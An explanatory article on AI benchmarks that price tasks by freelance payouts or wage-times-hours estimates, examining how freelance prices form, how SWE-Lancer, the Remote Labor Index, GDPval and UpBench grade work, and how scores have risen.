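# Pricing AI evaluation tasks by freelance payouts and professional wages

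## What it means to put a price on a task

Some AI benchmarks assign a dollar value to each task. A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a fixed scoring method, which researchers use to compare AI systems. Most benchmarks give the percentage of tasks a system passes, and priced benchmarks also give a dollar total. The price of a task is either what a client once paid a freelancer for the same job or the hours a professional would need multiplied by an hourly wage. Since early 2025, several research groups, including OpenAI, have published priced benchmarks, and the results have appeared in press coverage of AI and jobs.

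Most of the systems tested are agents. *Work Agents* (Xu, Du and colleagues, 2026) defines an agent for this sort of work as a model plus a "harness". The model selects the next action. The harness is the surrounding software that supplies the model with information, runs its tools and carries out its actions on files and applications. With a suitable harness, an agent can produce a finished spreadsheet or video as well as text.

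### A browser game for $1,485

*Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues, 2025), which describes a benchmark of 240 mostly freelance projects, prints the brief, or written description of the work, for a browser game called Mega Merge. Objects fall into a box, matching objects merge into higher-level ones, and the player tries to reach the highest level before the box fills up. The game has to run on phones and desktops, respond to touch and mouse, stay under 5 MB, play relaxing music and make a gratifying sound at every merge. The deliverable, which is what the freelancer hands over at the end, is a folder of code, images and audio files.

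The Washington Post (2026), writing about what appears to be the same project, reported that a human made the game for $1,485 and that Sonnet, an AI model from Anthropic, made a version for less than $30. The best AI version was playable but ignored an instruction that the game have a brewing theme, so a client who wanted that theme would still have needed somebody to finish the job.

Suppose, though, that the next agent follows the brief exactly and is credited with $1,485. That might mean that the client would have saved about $1,455, that the agent has a skill that people pay well for, that it could do other jobs at around the same price, or that it is more advanced than an agent that only manages $200 jobs. These are four different claims, and one completed job does not support them equally.

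The benchmark's dollar figures are also less certain than they look, because some are estimates rather than actual payments. Mazeika and colleagues took costs from the professionals' own reports, and they accepted either the money the freelancer earned or what the professional thought was a fair price for recreating the work from scratch.

### Five quantities behind one number

Much of the confusion about priced tasks comes from treating five quantities as one: the price paid, the time the worker spends, the employer's full cost, the task's value to the client, and its difficulty.

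The price, or payout, is the money a client actually paid a worker for a finished job. The worker's cost is the time the job took, which can be expressed in money as the least the worker would have accepted. *Who Benefits from Online Gig Economy Platforms?* reports a survey that asked freelancers for the lowest rate at which they would still have done their last hourly job. In the survey's example, someone who earned $10 an hour, and would have worked for $9.00 but not for $8.99, had a cost of $9.00. The remaining dollar is a gain to the worker and is part of the price but not the cost.

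The employer's full cost is higher than the price. An employee's fully loaded cost is the wage plus benefits, payroll taxes and overhead. A client who hires a freelancer avoids much of that, but someone on the client's side still has to write the brief, choose a candidate and check the result.

The value of a task to the client is what the client gains from the finished work, such as new sales or a prevented loss. A client who hires someone presumably expects the work to be worth more than it costs, so the payout is a rough lower bound on the value the client expected. It doesn't set an upper bound or guarantee that the client received that value.

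Difficulty is how likely a given worker or AI system is to fail at a task, and it has no natural unit in dollars. In *GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark of professional tasks from 44 occupations, experts rated each task's difficulty from 1 to 5 and estimated its completion time separately. Difficulty also depends on who is doing the task. According to *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation*, the Center for AI Safety's 2026 update on the Remote Labor Index, transcribing music can be quick for a skilled professional but is still beyond current models, while the same models finish some digital art in minutes that would take a person hours.

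A task's payout, its labor cost, its full cost to the buyer, its value and its difficulty can differ widely, as an invented case shows. An online shop's checkout starts to reject every card from one large bank. A freelancer who knows the payment software finds a mistyped setting in ten minutes and charges a minimum fee of $60. At the lowest rate the freelancer would accept, $30 an hour, the ten minutes cost $5. The shop's manager spends an hour writing the request, granting access and testing the result, which adds $50 and brings the shop's full cost to $110. Without help, the shop would have needed two more days to find the fault, losing $2,000 in profit a day, so the fix is worth $4,000. The job was trivial for the freelancer but beyond the manager's ability. One could defend pricing it at $5, $60, $110 or $4,000, and a benchmark that uses payouts would record it at $60.

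A task's price can also exceed its value to the client. An animator may spend a hundred careful hours on a video for a product that the client then cancels, leaving the client with a large bill for a video that is worth nothing to them.

Organizations often blend these quantities on purpose when they set prices. Open Collective, a platform that manages money for community groups, pays outside programmers bounties for work on its software. Until July 2020, it set bounties by complexity alone: $100 for minimal or unknown complexity, $200 for simple and $500 for medium. It has since switched to bounties between $100 and $1,000 that depend on an issue's importance as well as its complexity. A $700 bounty could now mark a hard problem or an easy one that the organization badly wants solved, so outsiders can infer less about difficulty from the price than they could under the old scale.

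Other prices come with even less information. In May 2024 Expensify, which makes software for business expenses, listed a $250 job to change who can post by default in one kind of chat room. The listing doesn't include an estimate of the hours involved or of the change's value to the company. The $250 is also only an offer until someone does the work and gets paid.

### Dollars and hours as measures of size

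An evaluator uses a price anchor when they measure a task's size or worth by its price. There are two kinds of price anchor, depending on whether a sale took place.

Evaluations that use freelance payouts usually take them from Upwork, an online platform for short, mostly remote jobs. Employers there post jobs at a fixed or hourly rate, freelancers bid, and the two sides negotiate (Brookings, *Is generative AI a job killer?*). In *Introducing the SWE-Lancer benchmark*, Miserendino, Wang and colleagues (2025) drew more than 1,400 software tasks from Upwork, with payouts that range from $50 for a bug fix to $32,000 for a new feature and total $1 million. Scale AI, a data company that helped build the Remote Labor Index, says freelance work is practical to use because each project has a clear brief, price and deliverable. Ordinary employment seldom offers all three. For example, nobody records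 how much of an office worker's salary pays for each task.

For work of that sort, evaluators construct an imputed price:

imputed price = human hours × hourly wage

The hourly rate in this formula is the reference wage. In GDPval, Patwardhan and colleagues multiplied the experts' average estimate of the completion time by the median wage for the occupation in US government statistics. In their cost analysis of the 220 tasks they released publicly, the average task took 404 minutes and came to $361, or about $54 an hour. The $361 is a calculated value rather than a payment. *Joules-to-GDP* (2026) applies the same formula to the same 220 tasks to express AI output in dollars, then compares those dollars with the energy the systems consumed.

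A time anchor measures a task's size by the time a skilled human needs, without converting that time into money. The best-known use is the time horizon, the task length, measured in human time, at which an AI system succeeds at a stated rate, usually 50%. At the 50% rate, a two-hour horizon means the system completes about half of the tasks that take a skilled person two hours.

Time horizons make sense only if work that takes people longer is also harder for AI. The Center for AI Safety accepts this for coding but did not find it on the Remote Labor Index, where the success rates of three recent models stayed flat or rose slightly as human hours increased. The finding rests on few successes, though. Of the 240 projects, the best model matched the human deliverable on about 38 (15.8%) and the weakest on about 15.

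The same jobs can rank quite differently by price than by time. In *What do “economic value” benchmarks tell us?*, a review for the research group Epoch AI, Brand and Burnham (2026) point out that projects in the Remote Labor Index took freelancers 29 hours on average and cost clients about $600, whereas two hours with an experienced corporate lawyer could cost more. The freelance project is about fourteen times as large as the legal task when measured by time, but may be smaller when measured by price. Rankings also differ within the index. The most expensive of its ten public projects, a set of apartment designs, took 22 hours, while a set of 3D product animations for earbuds took 60 hours and cost less.

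Evaluators wanted scores in dollars because the percentage of tasks passed counts a $50 bug fix and a $32,000 feature equally and is hard to relate to anything outside the test. Miserendino and colleagues hoped that a score in money would help research into AI's economic impact. Patwardhan and colleagues were drawn to tests on economically relevant tasks because these might give earlier notice of a technology's effects than adoption rates and GDP growth, which reveal them only once the technology has spread.

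The choice of unit changes the results. When the Remote Labor Index came out in October 2025, the best agent, Manus, had an automation rate of 2.5%, meaning that human judges found its deliverable at least as good as the professional's on 2.5% of projects. According to Scale AI, its score in dollars was $1,720 out of $143,991, which is 1.2%, or about half the automation rate.

### From a priced task to economic value

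Mazeika and colleagues warn that an agent with a perfect score on their benchmark might still do worse than people at kinds of work it leaves out. Brand and Burnham expect progress on these benchmarks to come with real usefulness, though more in helping with separate tasks than in replacing whole jobs. Scores in dollars are still easy to overinterpret. Scale AI, for example, wrote that Manus "earned $1,720", although no client paid for its work.

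Suppose an agent passes a set of priced tasks, and someone concludes that it can do that many dollars' worth of economically valuable work. That conclusion needs something like the following premises, illustrated throughout with the $1,485 game.

1. A payout reflects what the market gives for the finished work. The $1,485 is then roughly the going rate for such a game, and not an accident of one client and one freelancer.
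2. Price rises with difficulty. An agent that can do $1,500 jobs is more capable than one that gets no further than $200 jobs.
3. The priced jobs represent the wider work. Success on a few hundred projects carries over to the freelance market, or the occupation, that they came from.
4. The task file contains what the price paid for. The client's money bought the game in the brief, and did not also buy a series of calls, two rounds of changes and a promise to fix bugs later.
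5. Hours times wage can stand in for a missing price. If somebody had sold the task, it would have fetched about that much.
6. Summed prices measure economic capability. An agent that passes tasks with a total price of $100,000 can produce about that much value, or save somebody about that much money.

Not every use of a priced benchmark needs all six premises. A researcher who only wants to rank tasks by difficulty relies on the link between price and difficulty, and can be quite wrong about what the work was worth to clients without much harm. For someone estimating how much money agents could save, that link hardly matters, because an easy job saves as much as a hard one at the same price. It matters much more whether the jobs are typical and whether their prices can sensibly be added up. The final premise also substitutes one of the five quantities for another, since it adds up prices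 and the total is supposed to measure value.

GDPval needs the fifth premise, which converts hours into dollars, but benchmarks that use real payouts can mostly do without it. An imputed price still raises the question of how well markets price work, because the median wage is also a market price. However, that wage is the price of an hour of employment, and an employer pays it whether or not the hour produces anything a client would buy.

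## How freelance jobs get their prices

The first premise in inferring economic value from task prices is that a payout, such as the $1,485 for the browser game, is roughly the going rate for the job. Its plausibility depends on how a client and a freelancer agree on a price, and on how different the price would have been if someone else had done the job.

### From posting to payment

A client on a platform such as Upwork starts by describing the work, listing the skills it needs and choosing between an hourly and a fixed-price contract. For a fixed-price job, the client typically sets a maximum budget. Freelancers find the job through a search or an email alert, and clients can also browse profiles and invite freelancers to apply.

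Applicants send a cover letter and a bid, which is either an hourly rate or a total for the project. *Price Floors and Employer Preferences* (Horton, 2017) describes a large platform where freelancers post an hourly rate on their profile and the application form offers that rate as the default bid. Many freelancers change it. In the 2023 survey behind *Who Benefits from Online Gig Economy Platforms?*, 45% of the 113 respondents said they always tailored their bids.

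The client then picks an applicant, with or without an interview. There is little haggling, since most people on the platform treat a bid as a take-it-or-leave-it offer. *The International Price of Remote Work* (Brinatti, Cravino and colleagues, 2023) found that the rates on freelancers' profiles differed from the rates they worked for by about 2% on average. So the price of a job is mostly what the chosen freelancer asked for, and a client who picks a different applicant usually pays a different price.

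On a fixed-price contract, the freelancer gets the agreed amount only after completing the project successfully. On an hourly contract, software on the freelancer's computer records the time and the platform guarantees payment for the hours billed. The platform takes a percentage as its fee. The client and freelancer then leave feedback on each other, and the feedback a freelancer receives influences what they can charge for later jobs.

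No one in this process has to work out a standard rate for the job, and some of the prices are probably rough guesses. *Monopsony and Employer Mis-optimization Explain Why Wages Bunch at Round Numbers* (Dube, Manning and Naidu, 2019) found that pay clusters at round numbers in administrative records, including those of online labor markets. Its tests pointed to employers setting pay imprecisely rather than workers misjudging figures just below a round number. A $500 budget may therefore be only a rough estimate.

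### Who pays when a job overruns

The type of contract determines who bears the cost when a job takes longer than planned. Say a freelancer charges $40 an hour for a job that both sides expect to take 20 hours, and it takes 30. On an hourly contract, the client pays $1,200 instead of $800. On a fixed-price contract for $800, the client pays nothing extra and the freelancer earns about $27 an hour.

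A freelancer who anticipates the risk will ask for more. If the job is equally likely to take 20 or 30 hours, a freelancer who charges $40 an hour needs a fixed price of $1,000 to cover the average of 25 hours, and probably wants somewhat more for taking the risk. The same job could therefore enter a benchmark at $800, $1,000 or $1,200, depending on the contract and on luck.

Fixed prices work best when the client can describe the whole job in advance. The freelancer then gains from finishing quickly, and the two sides have little to argue about. Fixed prices work badly when the client's wishes change halfway through, because each change must be renegotiated with a freelancer who already knows the project and would be awkward to replace. Hourly contracts handle changes more easily, but they give the freelancer less reason to hurry. *Asymmetric Information in Wage Contracts* (Herbst, 2025)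 reports an online experiment in which hourly pay reduced the value of workers' output by about 6%.

Siddiq and Zhang (2026) analyzed 2.26 million Upwork contracts in *Human Capital, AI, and Labor Commoditization*, and 61% were fixed-price. Most research on what affects freelance prices, however, looks at hourly work. *Who Benefits from Online Gig Economy Platforms?* leaves fixed-price jobs out of its main analysis because its data do not show how they vary in length and complexity. Horton's experiment covered only hourly jobs, and Brinatti and colleagues measured hourly rates. A benchmark built on payouts uses project totals, and the effects below apply to those totals only to the extent that freelancers who charge more per hour also charge more per job.

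### Reputation and the newcomer's problem

A client who has never worked with a freelancer has to judge them by their profile, where the platform's badges are prominent. To earn the "Top Rated" badge on the platform that Brinatti and colleagues studied, a freelancer needed a job success rate of at least 90% and $1,000 in earnings over the previous year, among other things. Freelancers with the badge earned about 14% more per hour than those without it, after adjustment for country, occupation, test scores, past earnings and several other characteristics. Some of that difference may reflect better work rather than the badge itself.

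Pay rises less consistently with the success rate alone. With the same adjustments, freelancers with a rate below 70% earned about 12% less than those with a rate from 95% to just under 100%. But freelancers with a perfect 100% also earned about 6% less than that group.

Newcomers to a freelance platform have no work record to show employers. *Inefficient Hiring in Entry-Level Labor Markets* (Pallais, 2014) tested how much this matters by hiring people at random on oDesk, which later became Upwork. According to the trial's registration, Pallais invited data-entry workers to apply for 10-hour jobs, and 3,767 of them asked for $3 an hour or less. Pallais hired 952 and gave some a detailed public evaluation and others a brief one. Getting hired substantially improved the workers' later employment, and so did getting the more detailed evaluation.

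Since Pallais chose the workers at random, the ones who got a job were no more able on average than the ones who did not. Getting a job mainly changed what later employers could see about a worker. A newcomer therefore has a good reason to accept a low price for a first job, because the review helps them get later work. A job that pays a newcomer $100 might then pay $150 to somebody who no longer needs the review. The experiment measured employment, though, so it does not show how large a discount newcomers give.

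### The worker's country

A worker's location affects pay more than the badge does. Brinatti and colleagues collected more than 100,000 profiles from one of the largest job platforms, along with job histories for about 30,000 of the workers. The workers all competed for remote jobs in the same marketplace and quoted their rates in US dollars, but those in India earned on average a third of what those in the United States earned. The worker's country accounted for 31% of the variation in hourly pay, more than all the other measured characteristics together, while the employer's country accounted for almost none.

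Part of the gap comes from differences in occupation and experience. After adjusting for these, Brinatti and colleagues found that freelance pay was about 2.2% higher in a country with 10% higher GDP per capita (an elasticity of 0.22). The elasticity was still 0.15 among people who worked for the same employer.

Local conditions clearly affect what freelancers charge, though some of the pay gap between countries may also reflect skills that a profile doesn't capture, such as writing clearer English. Exchange rates help separate the two, because a currency can gain value without any change in workers' skills. When a worker's currency rose by 10% against the dollar, the worker's dollar pay rose by about 2%, which is close to what the comparison between countries would suggest. A plausible explanation is that dollars had become worth less to the worker relative to a local job, so the worker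 asked for more of them.

A going rate is hard to define because a payout partly reflects where the freelancer lives, which the task file normally doesn't indicate. Evaluators who impute prices face the same problem when they choose which country's wage to use.

### Competition, bargaining power and fees

Freelance prices can stay above the least that anyone would accept, even when many freelancers compete for work. On the platform studied in *Who Benefits from Online Gig Economy Platforms?*, about 16,600 applicants a month competed for 5,600 hourly jobs in 2008–2010, and only 1,100 of them were hired. The freelancers who got jobs charged on average 28% more than their costs.

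The study gives two main reasons. First, clients don't regard freelancers as interchangeable. A difference of one standard deviation in an index of freelancers' characteristics affected demand as much as a 38% difference in pay. When clients hired, they chose someone from the cheapest tenth of the bids only slightly more than 10% of the time. Second, looking through applications is tedious. Clients considered 18 applicants on average, at an estimated cost of $1.21 each, and tended to read the earliest applications first. Later applicants expect more competition, and the same worker bid about 3.6% lower as the 60th applicant than as one of the first ten. The number of bidders therefore affects the price, but much less than the freelancer's country does.

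Clients can also have bargaining power. An employer has monopsony power if it can cut pay without losing many workers. In *Monopsony in Online Labor Markets*, Dube, Jacobs and colleagues (2020) measured this on Amazon Mechanical Turk by analyzing a large set of tasks from the site and reanalyzing five experiments that had randomized pay. Employers there post very small tasks, some of which take less than a minute, and pay can be as low as one cent, according to the US Bureau of Labor Statistics. Both methods gave a labor supply elasticity of around 0.1, which means an employer who cuts pay by 10% loses only about 1% of its workers.

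In the textbook model of monopsony, an employer that makes full use of its power pays

wage = value of the worker's extra output × e / (1 + e)

where e is the elasticity. With e = 0.1, the worker gets about 9% of the value they add. Real employers may well pay more than the model predicts, but a price on Mechanical Turk could still be a small fraction of what the work is worth to the buyer. This result does not carry over directly to Upwork, because Mechanical Turk employers set the pay and Upwork freelancers make their own bids. The estimates from the bidding platform are much less lopsided. There, an hour of work created about $4.24 in gains beyond what the two sides could get elsewhere, of which the freelancer received 46%.

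Platform rules and fees also affect prices. This platform kept 10% in 2008–2010, so a freelancer who wanted to take home $900 had to bid $1,000. Freelancers also have to charge enough to cover the unpaid time they spend on failed applications. How much of a fee ends up in the price depends on how clients react, since they can choose not to hire. When the researchers simulated an extra 10% charge on clients, fewer jobs led to a hire and freelancers' net pay did not rise.

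Platforms can also sell visibility. *How Do Intermediaries Shape Labor Market Efficiency?* (Haanwinckel, Sahni and Waisman, 2025) reports an experiment with 465,000 employers on a large job platform, in which ads moved paying members to the top of the search results. Employers gave those workers more attention, and overall hiring fell by 0.9%. The effect on hiring was small, and the effect on pay could be different, but the result means that a client's shortlist can depend on who bought a better position.

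Horton ran the clearest experiment on changing a job's price without changing the job, randomly assigning 159,656 new hourly job openings to have no minimum wage or a minimum of $2, $3 or $4 an hour. Neither clients nor freelancers knew about the experiment, and freelancers who bid too low saw only an instruction to raise their bid. With the $4 minimum, hired workers earned about 15% more per hour, and the share of openings that led to a hire fell by 2 percentage points from 35%.

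The effect was larger for administrative jobs, where hourly pay rose by nearly 40% with the $4 minimum. But hours fell by about 20%, partly because clients switched to more productive workers who needed less time. Multiplying the two changes (1.4 × 0.8) gives a total bill about 12% higher. This is a rough estimate, since some clients hired nobody and others may have cut back the work. It suggests that project totals vary less than hourly rates, which helps benchmarks that use payouts. A minimum can also remove cheap jobs from the market. After the experiment, the platform introduced a minimum for everyone, and in the 2025 version of the paper Horton reports a large drop in postings of the jobs it affected.

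### The same job for two freelancers

The estimates from Brinatti and colleagues make it possible to put rough prices on one job for different people. Take an invented 20-hour job, editing a set of product videos. A freelancer in the United States with a success rate between 95% and 100%, but no Top Rated badge, charges $40 an hour, or $800 in total. The price for somebody else is then

price = $800 × country factor × rating factor

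Let the other freelancer live in a country whose GDP per capita is one-sixteenth of the US figure. With an elasticity of 0.22, the country factor is (1/16)^0.22, or about 0.54. The badge multiplies the price by about 1.14, and a success rate between 80% and 90% multiplies it by about 0.96. This gives four possible prices:

| Freelancer's location | Top Rated, 95–100% success | No badge, 80–90% success |
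|---|---|---|
| United States | $913 | $769 |
| Country with 1/16 of US GDP per capita | $496 | $418 |

A Top Rated American would get $913 and a lower-rated freelancer in the poorer country would get $418 for the same brief and the same 20 hours of work. Most of the difference comes from the country. If they swapped ratings, the American would get $769 and the other freelancer $496.

The gap is less certain than the example makes it look, because the example assumes that both people need 20 hours and do equally good work. If the better-paid freelancer needed only 15 hours, their bill would fall from $913 to about $685. Using the smaller elasticity of 0.15, from workers with the same employer, would raise the Top Rated price in the poorer country from $496 to about $602. But the example also leaves out the client's mood, the number of bidders and the risk of overrun, which all add to the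 spread.

In the job histories that Brinatti and colleagues examined, a freelancer's hourly rate changed from one recorded job to the next in 76% of cases. The median increase was about 28% and the median decrease about 20%. Some of those changes must reflect differences between the jobs. Rates vary more between freelancers. Siddiq and Zhang found that an individual's hourly rate on Upwork typically had a standard deviation of about $8, compared with about $46 for posted rates across freelancers.

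So the first premise is only loosely true. The $1,485 payout for the browser game is evidence that such a game costs somewhere from the high hundreds to a few thousand dollars, so the difference between that payout and a $1,000 one may not mean much. Adding up hundreds of payouts partly cancels out accidents such as a rushed client or an unusually low bid. But if most of the freelancers come from rich countries, or most from poor ones, the total shifts in one direction however many jobs the benchmark contains.

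### Prices and hiring since ChatGPT

Past payouts also become outdated, and generative AI may be speeding this up. If AI helps weaker freelancers more than stronger ones, clients have less reason to pay for a strong profile. Siddiq and Zhang looked for this effect, which they call the commoditization of labor, in the records of 49,610 Upwork freelancers from January 2021 to March 2026.

Siddiq and Zhang first built a model for each quarter to predict how many contracts a freelancer would get. Its inputs were the freelancer's posted hourly rate and three kinds of "human capital" information: self-description, credentials and reputation on the platform. A language model turned the written parts of each profile into numbers. Siddiq and Zhang then used Shapley values to split each prediction into contributions from the four inputs. An input's Shapley value is the average change in the prediction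 when it is added to the model, taken over every combination of the other inputs. Finally, they compared occupations with more and less exposure to AI by how these contributions changed after ChatGPT came out in November 2022.

Contracts for translation, the most exposed work, fell by about 7.0% relative to work with no exposure. The combined contribution of human capital fell by 7.8%, and the contribution of price rose by 1.1%. In the last four quarters, the human capital contribution fell by 10.1% and the price contribution rose by 1.8%.

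The 7.8% is less informative than it looks. Siddiq and Zhang point out that the four contributions have to add up to predicted demand, so when demand falls by about 7%, at least one of them must fall too. A profile also shows what kind of work somebody does. If clients need fewer translators, this may show up in the model as a lower contribution from translators' profiles, even if clients care about credentials as much as before.

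The contribution of price rose against the general decline. This could mean that clients have become keener on low prices, or that they now take a high price as a sign of quality. To tell these apart, Siddiq and Zhang compared the more expensive half of freelancers with the cheaper half. In the most exposed work, demand shifted toward the cheaper half by an extra 3.2% over the whole period after ChatGPT, which was not statistically significant, and by a statistically significant 7.9% in the last four quarters.

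In a tougher check, they shuffled the AI exposure scores among the 102 job categories 2,000 times. About 12% of the shuffles produced a late shift in price at least as large as the real one. Only 0.5% produced both that shift and an equally large fall in the advantage of strong profiles. Commoditization is a reasonable reading of these results, but the evidence for the price shift alone is fairly weak.

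The study counts contracts and does not measure what clients paid for them. It also takes posted rates from a single snapshot in March 2026, which misses freelancers who had closed their accounts. But if clients are moving toward cheaper freelancers, the average payout for a given job will fall even if nobody lowers their rate. A benchmark with payouts from 2021 would then overstate what the same work costs now.

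It is harder to say how far this applies to AI benchmarks, because they contain a lot of software and design work. Siddiq and Zhang used an exposure scale from 0 to 1, on which translation scores 0.8, software development 0.053 and graphic design 0. The scale measures the share of an occupation's tasks that a language model alone could speed up by at least half, and doesn't account for agents that write and test code. If AI has already changed hiring for software and design, the study's comparison group includes some affected freelancers, and its estimates are probably too low.

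## Benchmarks built on what clients paid

Three benchmarks take their task prices from freelance payouts: OpenAI's SWE-Lancer, the Remote Labor Index, and UpBench, which Upwork's researchers built. SWE-Lancer's prices come from the client, the Remote Labor Index's mostly from the freelancers, and UpBench's from Upwork's payment records. A fourth benchmark also reports freelance earnings, but its prices are a statistical model's predictions, not amounts that clients paid.

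### Where the payouts come from

According to Expensify, all 1,488 tasks in SWE-Lancer come from its freelance program and the open-source code of its app. The tasks vary mostly in size, from small bug fixes to large new features. Expensify says payouts start at $250, but OpenAI and LLM Stats' *SWE-Lancer (IC-Diamond subset)*, a page that tracks scores on part of the benchmark, both give a minimum of $50. The $1 million total averages about $670 per task.

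Expensify advertises jobs at a stated price, and freelancers compete by proposing how they would do the work. Its payouts should therefore depend less on the freelancer's country or reputation than most Upwork prices do, which makes them easier to compare. But they only show what one company was willing to pay for work on one app. A small firm with fewer customers might pay $300 for a fix that is worth $1,000 to Expensify.

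The Remote Labor Index started with freelancers instead. Mazeika and colleagues posted a job on Upwork for each category of work that suited their benchmark and asked the people they hired for samples of past projects. The 358 freelancers they recruited had done an average of 89 jobs on the platform. They supplied 550 projects, each with a brief, any input files and the finished deliverable, and Mazeika and colleagues kept 207 of them.

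The freelancers received between $15 and $200 per project, with an average of $41, for a copy of their old work. This payment is separate from the price in the benchmark, which is what the freelancer reported earning from the original job.

Some projects had no original client. Mazeika and colleagues added 7 projects by commissioning new work and buying samples of unusual kinds of work. They also found 33 pieces of digital work online and asked the creators how long the work had taken and what their labor was worth. (The counts from all sources add up to 247, so a few projects probably dropped out before the final 240.) If a piece had not been sold, its price could be the professional's own estimate.

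Mazeika and colleagues say that clients paid for most of the projects, so these estimates are a minority. Still, an estimate is weaker evidence than a payout, because an animator who made a short film for fun can say it would cost $3,000 without finding a client willing to pay that much.

The real payouts are also imperfect because they depend on what freelancers remember and choose to report. Many freelancers gave round numbers, and when someone gave a range, Mazeika and colleagues used the midpoint. They did not adjust old prices for inflation, though most projects with a known date were less than five years old. It is also unclear whether the freelancers reported what the client paid or what was left after the platform's fee.

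The averages of $633 and 28.9 hours per project are far above the medians of $200 and 11.5 hours, because a few very large projects cost up to $22,500 and took up to 450 hours. The two averages imply a rate of about $22 an hour, but they cover slightly different sets of projects. Mazeika and colleagues have prices for 95% of the projects and times for 84%. The benchmark's total value of $143,991 therefore covers about 228 of the 240 projects, and an agent earns no dollars for completing any of the others.

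Mazeika and colleagues also edited the projects, putting every brief into the same format and replacing clients' names and logos with invented ones. Sometimes the freelancer had delivered extra features that the edited brief doesn't request, and the judges get a note to ignore them. The original price presumably still includes those features, so it is slightly too high for the job the agent gets. This can't matter much overall, because fewer than 20 projects have notes of any kind.

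*UpBench* (Yi, Liu and colleagues, 2025) has the best evidence that clients paid the stated prices. It uses 322 completed jobs from Upwork's records, all with verified payments. Each is a fixed-price job with a single milestone, meaning that the client made one payment for one piece of work. *UpBench* excludes hourly jobs because their scope and results are harder to define.

UpBench, however, has less information about what the client received. The experts who prepared the tasks saw the job post and its attachments, but not the messages between client and freelancer or the delivered work. The Remote Labor Index includes the deliverable but relies on the seller to report the price. UpBench's jobs are also easier. Yi and colleagues describe them as simple, well-defined and of low complexity.

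### What counts as a finished job

SWE-Lancer grades its coding tasks with end-to-end tests, which run the whole app and imitate a user. For a bug that shows the wrong total on an expense report, a test might log in, create a report, add two expenses and check the total on the screen. Many older coding benchmarks rely on unit tests, which check a small piece of code in isolation. Expensify argues that a model can pass unit tests by matching familiar patterns without understanding the problem. According to LLM Stats, experienced software engineers verified SWE-Lancer's tests three times.

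SWE-Lancer also has management tasks, which require no code. Before Expensify hires a freelancer for a job, a manager reads the proposals and chooses one. In a management task, the model reads the same proposals and passes if it chooses the same one.

The dollar values of these tasks are hard to interpret. Expensify says that every task has an actual payout, but presumably it paid that money for the software change, not for deciding whom to hire. A model that picks the winning proposal for a $1,000 job gets credit for $1,000 without having done the job. It can also succeed by luck, since a random guess among four proposals is right a quarter of the time, whereas random code almost never fixes a bug.

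Software tests can't tell whether a logo looks professional, so the Remote Labor Index uses human judges. They read the brief, look at the freelancer's deliverable and the AI's, and rate the AI's work on a three-point scale:

1. It falls short of the brief or is much worse than the freelancer's work, and a reasonable client would not accept it.
2. It meets the brief as well as the freelancer's work does, and a reasonable client would accept it.
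3. It meets the second standard and is better overall than the freelancer's work.

Three people judge each deliverable independently, and the majority decides. A rating of 2 or 3 counts toward the automation rate. If the freelancer's version has small flaws, the judges must forgive similar flaws in the AI's version, so the standard for a cheap job is what the freelancer delivered for that price. Judges spend at most about 20 minutes on a comparison, and the average was 11.4 minutes when the benchmark came out. They were this fast because many AI deliverables had obvious faults, and the instructions told them to stop as soon as they found one that made the work unusable.

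Mazeika and colleagues report that judges agreed 94.4% of the time, but high agreement is easy to reach when nearly every deliverable fails. Two judges who each passed a random 2.5% of deliverables would agree on about 95% of them. The follow-up checks are better evidence of the judges' accuracy. Mazeika and colleagues reviewed every deliverable that the judges had passed, and two members of the team re-examined rejected work on 50 random projects and found no wrongful rejections.

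With a sample of 50, however, they could only conclude with 95% confidence that wrongful rejections affected no more than 5.8% of comparisons. That is more than twice the best automation rate at the time. The check shows that agents failed most projects, but it is too imprecise to distinguish a best rate of 2.5% from one of 5%.

For each job in UpBench, experts with top ratings as freelancers on Upwork write a rubric, or checklist. They divide the job into 5 to 20 criteria and label each one critical, important, optional or a pitfall to avoid. For a market research job, a critical criterion might be that the spreadsheet lists 50 companies, and an optional one that it has a column for phone numbers. An expert then marks each criterion as pass or fail. The agent completes the job only if it passes every critical and important criterion.

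A rubric shows why a deliverable failed, but it can miss what a client cares about. Mazeika and colleagues tried rubrics and gave them up because some work, particularly design work, met the listed requirements but fell below professional standards. Yi and colleagues also acknowledge that their criteria favor things that are quick to verify and don't fully capture taste and polish. In their pseudocode, the agent receives the rubric with the job post. If the experiments worked that way, the agents had a list of requirements that the original freelancers never saw.

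Human grading is expensive, so the Center for AI Safety tried to automate it for the Remote Labor Index with an AI judge that opens both deliverables in the relevant software and compares them. The center adjusted the threshold until the AI judge passed about 3% of the work of four earlier models, close to the 3.3% that human judges had passed. But on two newer models, the AI judge passed 17.9% of GPT-5.5's work, compared with 6.25% for human judges, and 18.8% of Opus 4.8's work, compared with 8.33%.

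For example, one job was to redesign a bathroom and produce a 3D model with realistic renders. GPT-5.5 made an attractive picture with an image generator, but its 3D model was crude and untextured. A judge has to open and inspect the 3D model to notice this, and current agents are not good at using 3D modeling software. The AI judge did rank the AI models in roughly the right order, so it may be useful for tracking relative progress.

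### Scores since 2025

When SWE-Lancer came out in February 2025, Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet earned the most of any model tested, $403,000 of a possible $1 million. *Can AI Freelancers Compete?* (Noever and McKee, 2025) reports that the top model solved about 26% of the coding tasks and 45% of the management tasks. Expensify inferred from this difference that AI might join software teams as an advisor before it works as a coder. The percentages are weak evidence for that, because a model can pass some management tasks by guessing. The $403,000 also overstates what the model could have earned as a freelance programmer, since part of it came from choosing proposals in the management tasks.

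The scores are now much higher. LLM Stats lists GPT-5.3 Codex at 81.4% and GPT-5.2 at 74.6% on IC-Diamond, a subset of coding ("individual contributor") tasks. Its 100% for the older GPT-5 is probably an error, because OpenAI's later models score lower. The 81.4% isn't strictly comparable with the early 26%, because the set of tasks and the harness may differ. Expensify's code is also public, so newer models may have been trained on some of the accepted fixes. Even so, the best models have gone from failing most of these coding jobs to passing most of them in about a year.

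When the Remote Labor Index launched in October 2025, scores ranged from 0.8% for Gemini 2.5 Pro to 2.5% for Manus. About 18% of the deliverables had corrupted files or similar technical problems, and about 36% were incomplete, including an eight-second video for a client who wanted eight minutes. The few successes included sound effects for a retro video game, a pair of Halloween advertisements and an interactive map of world happiness scores.

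The leaderboard in Scale Labs' *Remote Labor Index (RLI)* shows how the top score has risen. The last column converts each rate into a number of projects.

| Agent | Automation rate | Projects out of 240 |
|---|---|---|
| Manus 1.0 | 2.5% | 6 |
| Manus 1.6 Max | 2.92% | 7 |
| Opus 4.5 | 3.75% | 9 |
| Opus 4.6 (CoWork) | 4.17% | 10 |
| GPT-5.5 | 6.25% | 15 |
| Opus 4.8 | 8.33% | 20 |
| Fable 5 | 15.8% | about 38 |

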